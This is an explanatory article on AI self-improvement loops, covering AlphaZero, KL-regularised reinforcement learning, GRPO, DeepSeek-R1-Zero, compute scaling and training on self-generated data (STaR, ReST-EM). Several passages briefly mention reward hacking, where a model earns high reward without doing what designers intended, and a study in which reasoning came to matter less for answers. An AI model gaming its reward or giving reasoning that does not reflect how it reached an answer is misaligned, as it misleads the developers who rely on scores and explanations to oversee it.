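# Reinforcement learning, automated evaluation, self-generated data and meta-learning in AI self-improvement

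## What is a self-improvement loop?

A self-improvement loop is a repeated process in which an AI system's own output helps produce a better version of that system. For example, a language model might write several thousand solutions to mathematics problems. A program checks the final answers, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that led to correct ones. The updated model writes the next batch of solutions.

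*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using self-improvement. Expert-written training data is scarce and expensive, and human feedback may become less informative as a model approaches the level of the people giving it. The idea also has older and more radical forms, such as I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. Most present systems change only one of their components.

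A *model* in this field is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or a board position, into an output. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. For a given input, the model assigns a probability to each possible output. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they think of it as a rule for choosing what to do. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task.

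An *evaluator* is anything that scores the model's work. It can be a person, a test suite, or a *reward model*, which is a second model that predicts the score people would give. A *verifier* is an evaluator that checks correctness by a fixed procedure, such as running code or checking a proof. The *reward* is the number a rollout receives. The *objective* is the quantity the training procedure is designed to increase or decrease, and the *update rule* is the procedure that turns data and rewards into new weights.

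In the loop, the model produces attempts, the evaluator scores them, the update rule changes the weights, and the changed model produces new attempts. Repetition matters because a stronger model reaches situations that the weaker one never reached, so the training data improves along with the model. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that any fixed method of generating data will soon fall behind the model that learns from it.

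A self-improvement loop can rely on outside components. Yang and colleagues allow outside verifiers, reward models and even teacher models, so long as the loop runs without continuous human labelling or correction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, as judged by some evaluator, without which a change can't be called an improvement.

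Four families of methods supply the parts:

- Self-generated data supplies the experience: answers, reasoning, games or whole new tasks that the model writes.
- Automated evaluation supplies the score, without a person having to read each attempt.
- Reinforcement learning supplies the change. It adjusts the policy by trial and error so that attempts with high rewards become more likely.
- Meta-learning looks for a better procedure for making changes. It might compare several update rules by the quality of the models they produce, and keep the best.

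The four methods overlap rather than run in sequence. Reinforcement learning needs attempts and scores, so it usually includes self-generated data and automated evaluation. A single model can both write answers and grade them, as in the "self-rewarding" language models that Chen and colleagues discuss. Meta-learning may use reinforcement learning to find a better procedure.

### AlphaZero, a complete small example

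AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is simple enough to follow from end to end. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method.

The system is built around one neural network, which takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, **p**, and a single number, *v*, that estimates how the game will end. The weights start at random values, so both outputs are useless at first.

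Before each move the program runs a search, which in training consisted of 800 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that the search has seldom tried, moves to which the network gives a high probability, and moves that have led to positions with high estimated values. The program then counts how often the search visited each move and converts the counts into a new set of probabilities, **π**. These are normally better than **p** because they take account of what happens several moves later. The program picks a move in proportion to the counts. DeepMind also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program would explore moves it might otherwise ignore.

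When the game ends, the rules of the game supply the result, *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. This is the reward. The update rule then adjusts the weights, θ, in small steps that reduce the following quantity:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network estimated *v* = 0.2 in a position from which the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes the estimate upwards. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. If the search assigns 80% and 20% to two legal moves and the network assigns 50% to each, the term is about 0.69. It falls to about 0.53 if training shifts the network to 70% and 30%, and reaches its minimum of about 0.50 when the network matches the search exactly. The third term discourages very large weights.

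The search improves on the network, the network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better network. *Simulation-based search*, by Silver and Barreto, describes algorithms of this kind as alternating between estimating how good the current policy is and using that estimate to form a better one. The value estimates must also agree with the final results of games. Without that constraint, a network that imitated its own search could drift in any direction.

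DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. The peer-reviewed account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018), reports that DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and only 16, of a newer generation, to train the networks, so most of the hardware went into generating data. DeepMind tested the trained copies against Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs in computer chess and shogi, and against AlphaGo Zero, its earlier self-taught Go program.

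| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| Shogi | about 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | about 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

AlphaZero's chess result against Stockfish looked more lopsided in the 2017 preprint, where it won 28 of 100 games and lost none. That match allowed one minute per move. The later match lasted 1,000 games and gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so its result is more reliable. In that match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

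Training could change very little of this system. DeepMind supplied the rules, which the search used to determine what position follows each move, when a game is over and who has won. The engineers also chose the shape of the network, the formula above and the schedule for shrinking the weight adjustments during training. Self-play could not have led AlphaZero to count a stalemate as a win or to replace its learning algorithm.

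### Improving an answer, the weights or the learning procedure

People use "self-improvement" for quite different things, and AlphaZero helps to separate them.

Its search leaves the weights unchanged, so a longer search gives a better move only in the current position. A language model does something similar when it drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it. Chen and colleagues write that such gains "evaporate" when the episode ends. The gains also depend on sound checking. The survey cites work in which models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback sometimes made their answers worse.

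Training in AlphaZero in effect makes the temporary gains of search permanent by improving the network's weights, and this improvement carries over to every later game.

Improving the learning procedure is different again, because it benefits future training. AlphaZero does almost none of this, but its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, is a modest example. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings with Bayesian optimisation, which tries out settings and uses the results to choose the next ones to try. Those settings affected the self-play games from which the network learned. AlphaZero reused them for chess, shogi and Go.

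In language-model systems, changes can also be stored in the *scaffold*, meaning the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that make it an agent. An agent that saves a useful routine to its library will later behave differently with the same weights. Silver and Sutton's definition of reinforcement learning covers this kind of adaptation because it includes any change in behaviour that comes from experience, but in most work on language models, the term means training that alters the weights.

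### Why board games are a special case

AlphaZero is evidence for a much narrower claim than that a system can teach itself anything, given enough computing power.

Only the algorithm is general, not the networks it produced. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Each new game required training a new network from random weights.

Board games also differ from most work because their rules determine who has won and a computer can simulate the whole game perfectly with little computation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) contrasts this with a self-driving car, whose objective would have to weigh prompt arrival against traffic law and human life. For robots, the simulator is more of a problem. Simulated physics misses the details of touch, so a robot arm that has to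 screw on a bottle cap needs practice with real bottles. AlphaZero played 44 million games in its nine hours of chess training, or about 1,360 per second, which is faster than any system can gain experience with real bottles, patients or customers.

Quanta Magazine named hidden information as a further obstacle, and in early 2018 AI had not yet mastered the video game StarCraft II, where players cannot see most of the map. Fortune (2018) reported that the IBM researcher Murray Campbell, writing in *Science* when AlphaZero's results appeared there, said the field should turn to "a new generation of games". Hidden information turned out to be the weaker obstacle. By 2025, Silver and Sutton listed poker, StarCraft II and Stratego among the games in which reinforcement learning had equalled or exceeded human players. These games can all run on a computer and have a winner.

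Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton write that agents of this type did not make the leap from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. They propose drawing rewards from measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system or resting heart rate for a health assistant, but they only sketch the idea and report no experiment. Their best example of recent progress is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This is a real advance beyond games. But a proof checker's result is as exact as checkmate, and the checker takes little compute to run, so AlphaProof is limited evidence about work where no such checker exists.

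Even within games, self-play can leave weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. KataGo is a Go program that learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into letting a large ring-shaped group of stones be captured, a strategy that human experts can learn to use.

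A program that practises against copies of itself becomes very good at the positions those copies reach, which is probably why no opponent had exploited the mistake before. KataGo's developer later added such positions to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against an updated version. A reward that correctly measured winning and a high average strength did not make the program reliable.

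### Three questions to ask of any system

Claims about self-improving AI become much easier to compare after three questions. What changes? What scores the change? And who may alter the scoring?

The questions about change and scoring resemble categories already used in the literature. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, hosted a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement that sorts contributions by "change targets" and "evidence of improvement", among other headings. Chen and colleagues classify systems by what they improve and by who validates the improvement. They concede that their scheme takes the objective as given and does not cover whether the criterion is still the right one. The question about altering the scoring fills this gap.

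In AlphaZero, the weights of one network change, the rules of the game score the results, and only DeepMind's engineers could have altered the scoring. The weights of a chatbot trained on human preferences also change, but a reward model does the scoring, and the developer can retrain that model whenever it seems to reward the wrong things. Silver and Sutton would go further and let the reward function adapt to users' feedback during learning, which would give users some control over the scoring and make the scoring itself a product of training.

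A system at the far end rewrites its own definition of "better" with no person reviewing the result. Chen and colleagues find few papers on such systems. In nearly all the work they survey, an automatic signal drives the loop while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. They cover only published research, so they may miss some of what the leading AI companies do internally, including using AI systems to do AI research.

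## How does reinforcement learning turn a score into a better model?

AlphaZero's search gave its network a better set of move probabilities to imitate for every position. Most reinforcement learning on language models has no such target. The model writes a complete answer, an evaluator returns a single number, and training has to turn that number into small changes across billions of weights.

### The objective

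For a prompt *x*, an answer *y* and a policy π, the usual objective is to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average reward over the answers the policy would write. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer.

The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a frozen copy of the base model. The distance between the two policies is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*) over the answers that the new policy generates. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the size of the penalty per unit of distance.

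Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, and training could raise this to 50%. If we treat "correct" and "wrong" as the only two outcomes, the KL divergence between the trained and base models is about 0.51. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.05 and expected reward rises by 0.4, so the change is worthwhile. With β = 1, the penalty is larger than the gain in reward, and the best policy solves the problem only 23% of the time.

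The penalty is there because the reward measures only part of what people want from a model. A base model writes fluent text and knows many facts, and a reward for correct arithmetic does nothing to protect either. The penalty also restrains reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended.

This objective covers both chatbots trained on human preferences and models trained on checkable problems. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, the two differ only in where the reward comes from.

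### The policy gradient

Training a neural network normally uses calculus to work out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. This fails when the score comes from a program that returns only 1 or 0, because the program's output has no usable slope.

The policy gradient gets around the problem. The expected reward is a sum over all possible answers, each answer's probability multiplied by its reward. A change in the weights alters the probabilities and leaves the rewards alone, so training needs only the slopes of the probabilities, which the network can supply. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over answers that the policy itself writes, and a batch of rollouts is enough to estimate it:

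∇*J*(θ) = E[*A*(*x*, *y*) · ∇ log π_θ(*y*|*x*)]

*J* is the expected reward, θ stands for the weights, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. *A* is the *advantage*, the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward on that prompt. Training makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the gradient estimate on average, because probabilities must add up to one and cannot all rise together, but it makes the estimate much less noisy. The KL penalty adds its own gradient.

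A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In the simplest version, every token in a rollout therefore receives the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake in its reasoning but still reaches the right number, training reinforces the mistake too. Over many rollouts, steps that tend to lead to correct answers should become more common, but the reward does not require the written reasoning to affect the answer.

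Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether rewarding correct answers makes a model's answers depend on its reasoning. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, cut the reasoning short at different points and measured how much the answer changed. In their main experiments, on a model with 3 billion weights, accuracy improved but the reasoning's influence on the answer fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning mattered little, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The influence rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. Adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer fixed much of the problem without reducing accuracy. The models were small and could often solve the puzzles without reasoning, so the result may not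 apply to long mathematical problems.

### GRPO in numbers

An update rule needs a way to set the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method in earlier work on language models, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, doesn't need this network. The model answers the same question several times, and their average reward is the baseline.

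Take eight answers, of which two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

- a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73
- a wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

The two correct answers get a strong push upwards and the six wrong ones a weaker push downwards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general rule that, if a fraction *p* of the answers is correct, the advantage is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) for each correct answer and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for each wrong one. The rarer correct or wrong answers are, the larger the magnitude of their advantage.

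| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the computing power used on that group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, keeps drawing new questions until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) drops the uniform groups instead, and permanently retires any question that the model already answers correctly at least 90% of the time.

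GRPO also inherits *clipping* from PPO. Training often reuses one batch of rollouts for several updates, so the policy gradually moves away from the one that generated the answers. Clipping compares each token's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a set range. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses DAPO's version, with limits of 0.28 above a ratio of 1 and 0.2 below it. If a token had a probability of 10%, clipping removes the incentive to raise it above 12.8% in a successful answer or to lower it below 8% in an unsuccessful one.

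GRPO's main benefit over PPO seems to be convenience. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one setting was left at its common default value. It did nearly as well once they tuned that setting, but it still needed the second network.

### What the best policy looks like

The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution:

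π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that π\* is the best policy. The objective equals β log *Z* − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so the objective is highest there. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

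Suppose exp(1/β) = 1,000, which means β is about 0.145, and the base model solves a problem 0.1% of the time. The formula multiplies the weight of correct answers by 1,000, giving 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, and leaves the weight of wrong answers at 0.999. The new success rate is 1/(1 + 0.999), or about 50%. A problem the base model solves 1% of the time would rise to about 91%, but a success rate of exactly zero would stay at zero.

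The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers. If the base model is ten times as likely to produce one correct proof as another, so is the optimal policy.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which makes the gap between right and wrong answers at least 2 instead of 1. The penalty therefore has less effect for the same β. In the earlier problem, with a starting rate of 10% and β = 1, the plain objective stops at 23%. Mroueh's formula for repeated rounds of GRPO gives 76% after one round and 53% after two, and settles at about 45%. Mroueh proves that the final rate is always higher than the starting rate if the starting rate is above zero. The formula describes an idealised GRPO that has no clipping and solves each round exactly.

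Real language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but correct answers can still be hard to find in practice. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 attempts contains no correct answer more than 98% of the time. The model may therefore learn nothing for long stretches, even though the optimal policy would solve the problem half the time.

GRPO can reinforce only the solutions a model produces. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Q, a programming language used in finance that appears in little public code. The model rarely produced correct programs unaided, and before training it solved 0.0% of the test problems. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 5.0%, helped by partial rewards for passing some of the tests. The model mostly learned to write valid Q, with the share of valid programs rising from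 3.1% to 89.1%. The researchers then placed solved examples in some of the training prompts, which helped the model produce correct solutions for GRPO to reinforce, and phased them out as training went on. The success rate rose to 26.3%, with no examples in the prompt at test time.

Success on one problem can also help with another, because the model uses the same weights for both. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using a simplified mathematical model, that a preference for one method of solving problems carries over to other prompts with similar features. This improves the model's answers to those prompts if the method works on them and makes them worse if it doesn't. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

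### When there is no KL penalty

Many recent recipes drop the penalty or weaken it until it has little effect. DAPO omits it, as does the starting recipe of Khatri and colleagues, who note that this matches other developers' reports of large-scale training. Long reasoning requires the policy to move far from the base model, and a strong penalty would prevent that. When an exact checker supplies the reward, designers also have less reason to fear that a policy that moves far will exploit a flaw in the reward.

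Developers who keep the penalty have changed how they apply it. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that early work on human preferences subtracted it from the reward, while work on reasoning often adds it to the training loss. In PPO, subtracting it from the reward means applying it to every token, so the total penalty can grow with the length of the answer. Guo and colleagues warn that this may stop a model from learning to reason at length.

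Even without the penalty, several things limit how far the policy moves. Training can only reinforce answers that the model samples, the learning rate keeps each step small, and clipping limits large changes in a token's probability. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) calculates that clipping alone keeps the KL divergence of each small step to the order of the clipping range squared, and a training run with DAPO behaved as predicted. This bound applies only to each step, so thousands of small steps can still take the policy far from the base model, and the objective has no term that pulls it back.

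Dropping the penalty isn't always safe. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without it when rewards were sparse and came only at the end of each attempt, and the error rose during training. Those experiments trained models from scratch, and their penalty tied the policy to its own recent version, so they don't directly contradict results from large pretrained models. But they suggest that recipes without a penalty are stable partly because they start from a strong pretrained model.

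### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the experiment that made this kind of training widely known. Its engineers applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion weights. They skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates worked examples, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

The reward came entirely from fixed rules and had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer, or whether a program passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning and its answer between set markers. Guo and colleagues did not use a reward model here because they had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

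Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. The penalty's weight, β, was only 0.001. Every 400 steps the engineers replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so after the first 400 steps the penalty was no longer based on distance from the original model.

The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The model's responses grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though no one had shown it examples of this or rewarded it directly. Part of the growth in length came from a higher limit. The engineers doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both length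 and accuracy jumped.

The comparison with AlphaZero is limited because AlphaZero started from random weights, while DeepSeek's base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues credit this exposure with giving the model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

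The gains were also uneven. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, and the model scored only 46.6% on a test of following precise instructions. DeepSeek-R1, the finished model, went through further training with human-edited examples and reward models, and scored 83.3% on that test. Its AIME score was 79.8%, hardly better than R1-Zero's.

### What more computing power buys

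R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on Nvidia H800 chips. That was 3.75% of the computing power used for pretraining, the earlier stage in which the base model learned from text. Developers have since used much more computing power for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. To find out how much such increases improve a model, they ran experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours.

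They measured the success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

*R_C* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start and *C* is the computing power used so far. *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches, *C*_mid is the computing power needed for half the possible gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and *B* = 2. It reaches 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 4,000, 58% after 8,000 and 59.5% after 16,000. The last doubling takes another 8,000 GPU-hours and adds less than two percentage points.

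GRPO itself causes some of this flattening, because a group of answers provides no training signal when all of them are correct or all are wrong. As the model improves, more of its groups are entirely correct.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion weights and correctly forecast the success rate at 100,000. They also found that a method that looks better in a short run may have a lower ceiling. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-weight one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

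It's less clear which details of the algorithm set the ceiling. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. But removing the same fix from the researchers' finished recipe made little difference on that model. Most of the recipe's other parts affected speed much more than the ceiling. Repeated runs of the same recipe differed by about two percentage points.

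These ceilings apply to a particular model, dataset and recipe, not to reinforcement learning in general, and estimating them takes long runs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could not determine the ceiling within its computing budget, so it used a simpler rule in which each doubling of compute adds a constant amount. That rule works only in the middle of the curve. Khatri and colleagues' main forecasts also extended only to about double the compute used for fitting. Cheng and colleagues tested both kinds of curve and found that their reliability depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

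Rising scores on held-out mathematics problems are also weak evidence of improvement on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

### What the designers fix

In all these experiments, training changes the weights while people choose the tasks, the reward, the update rule and the stopping point.

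The choice of training tasks determines what a model can get better at. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because it could not easily check them. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training, the model improved at coding but not in every other subject. A model can have some influence on which tasks it trains on. For example, Khatri and colleagues' recipe retires questions that are easy for the model, but the model can't change the 90% rule for retiring them or write its own questions.

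The reward can include preferences that no one would infer from benchmark scores. For DeepSeek-R1, the engineers added a reward for staying in one language. It made the model slightly less accurate, but they kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read. People also choose the update rule, and GRPO cannot change its own clipping range, its β or the model it uses as a reference.

When to stop training depends partly on cost, since additional training brings smaller gains, and partly on how far the designers trust the reward. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training lasted 1,700 steps, but its designers used rewards based on human preferences only for the final 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

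## How can a model learn from data it made itself?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during its training, and each batch was used only briefly to update the model. A simpler method saves the correct answers and *fine-tunes* the model on them, which means training it further so that it becomes more likely to write those answers. Nobody has to supply worked solutions. But it isn't obvious why a model would improve by training on text it could already write.

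A model needs a filter to learn from data it made itself. If it trains on a fair sample of its own answers, the expected gradient, E[∇ log π(*y*|*x*)], is exactly zero, because the probabilities always add up to one and so their gradients sum to zero. The finite sample still introduces random error, which can build up over many rounds into model collapse, the subject of a later section.

### What the filter adds

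Suppose a model answers a problem with one correct proof 6% of the time, a different correct proof 4% of the time, and something wrong the other 90%. If a checker removes the wrong answers, 60% of the remaining answers are the first proof and 40% are the second. The model wrote all of this data, and the checker added information about which attempts were correct.

In symbols, the filtered answers follow the distribution

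*q*(*y*|*x*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) · π(*y*|*x*) / *p*

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the model's success rate. This is the optimal policy from the previous section when the KL penalty shrinks to nothing.

The amount of information in a verdict on an attempt depends on how difficult the problem is for the model. The verdict carries one bit if the model succeeds half the time, about 0.47 bits if it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and none if it always succeeds or always fails.

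### STaR and the use of hints

An early version of this loop for language models is the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and a set of questions with known answers but no written reasoning. The loop has four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, typically ten, and have it write reasoning and an answer for every question.
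2. Keep the reasoning that led to the known answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep this reasoning too if it ends in the right answer.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and use the result to start the next round.

Step 3, called rationalization, deals with questions the model can't yet solve. For example, one training question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the answer, "grocery cart", as a hint, the model only has to explain why it is correct. The researchers then delete the hint from the training example, so the model learns to write the explanation as if it had reached the answer unaided.

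On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it only saw worked examples and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. STaR raised the score to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. Hints mattered less on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where they raised the score from 10.1% to 10.7%. In an addition task, hints let the model learn sums of several lengths at once, while without them it had to master one length before it made progress on the next.

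The filter checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that knew the answers to half of 100 questions and guessed the rest would get about 60 right, and the filter would keep the worthless reasoning behind the ten or so correct guesses. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions make this problem worse. The loop also needs a model that already has some ability. With GPT-2, an older and smaller model, it failed to start even on addition.

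Hints may add to the problem, because an explanation written to fit a known answer may not show how to find it. In preliminary experiments for ReST-EM, a later method from Google DeepMind, hints led to many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. ReST-EM therefore leaves hints out and relies on drawing more samples.

### ReST-EM

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes ReST-EM, a method that alternates between sampling and fitting. In the sampling step, the current model writes 32 solutions to each training problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, or 64 programs for each problem in APPS, a set of coding tasks. The method then discards solutions that don't match the known answer and programs that fail the test cases. The fitting step fine-tunes the base model on the rest.

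"EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard method in statistics, and it gives a reason to expect the loop to work. For any distribution *q* made up only of correct answers to a problem,

log *p* ≥ −KL(*q* ‖ π)

The sampling step chooses the *q* that makes the two sides equal, which is the filtered distribution above. The fitting step holds *q* fixed and changes the weights to reduce the divergence. This raises the right-hand side, and log *p* must stay at or above it, so the success rate can't fall. This guarantee applies to one training problem, not to new problems, and it assumes unlimited samples and a fitting step that reduces the divergence.

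The results reflect that limit. Accuracy on the MATH test rose by 5.94 percentage points for a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model and by 6.34 for a large one. Repeating the loop helped the large model, which reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples per problem. On APPS, however, a second round lowered the test score while the training score kept rising. APPS has only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 for MATH, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model learns the particular training problems too closely.

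The large model also scored higher when fine-tuned on its own solutions than on human ones, perhaps because its own were closer to what it would naturally write. The researchers compared the two kinds of solution on about 5,000 questions, training the model on either one human solution or one randomly chosen correct model solution per question. This is more informative than the headline comparison, which used several model solutions per problem but only one human solution.

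STaR and ReST-EM both start each round from the original weights and train on the new data. When the DeepMind team instead continued training the previous round's model, performance on APPS was similar, but the gains carried over less well to HumanEval, a different coding test.

### Easy problems and wrong answers

Filtering favours problems that the model can already solve. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem it solves 90% of the time and ten at one it solves 10% of the time. On average, the filter keeps nine answers to the easy problem and one to the hard one, so most of the fine-tuning is on the easy problem. There is also a 35% chance that all ten attempts at the hard problem fail, which leaves it out of the training data.

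ReST-EM therefore keeps at most ten solutions per problem. With 32 attempts at each, the easy problem would yield about 29 correct answers and the hard one about three. Keeping only ten of the 29 reduces the ratio from about 9:1 to roughly 3:1.

How does this compare with reinforcement learning? At the first step, they are the same. Fine-tuning on correct answers raises the average of *r* · log π_θ over answers sampled from the current policy, and the gradient of that quantity is

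E[*r*(*x*, *y*) · ∇ log π_θ(*y*|*x*)]

Zelikman and colleagues point out that this is the policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline. If training averages over only the kept answers instead of all attempts, the gradient is larger by a constant factor. Capping the number of answers per problem changes the balance between problems, so the update no longer exactly matches the policy gradient.

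After that first step, reinforcement learning soon draws new answers from the changed policy, whereas ReST-EM keeps training on the answers it collected at the start of the round. From the second round on, even the first step differs, because ReST-EM collects answers from an improved model but restarts training from the base model.

The other difference is what happens to wrong answers. Filtering drops them, and they become less likely only because the correct ones become more likely. GRPO pushes them down directly:

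| In ten attempts | Problem solved 90% of the time | Problem solved 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all kept by an uncapped filter | 9 | 1 |
| GRPO advantage of each correct answer | +0.33 | +3.00 |
| GRPO advantage of each wrong answer | −3.00 | −0.33 |

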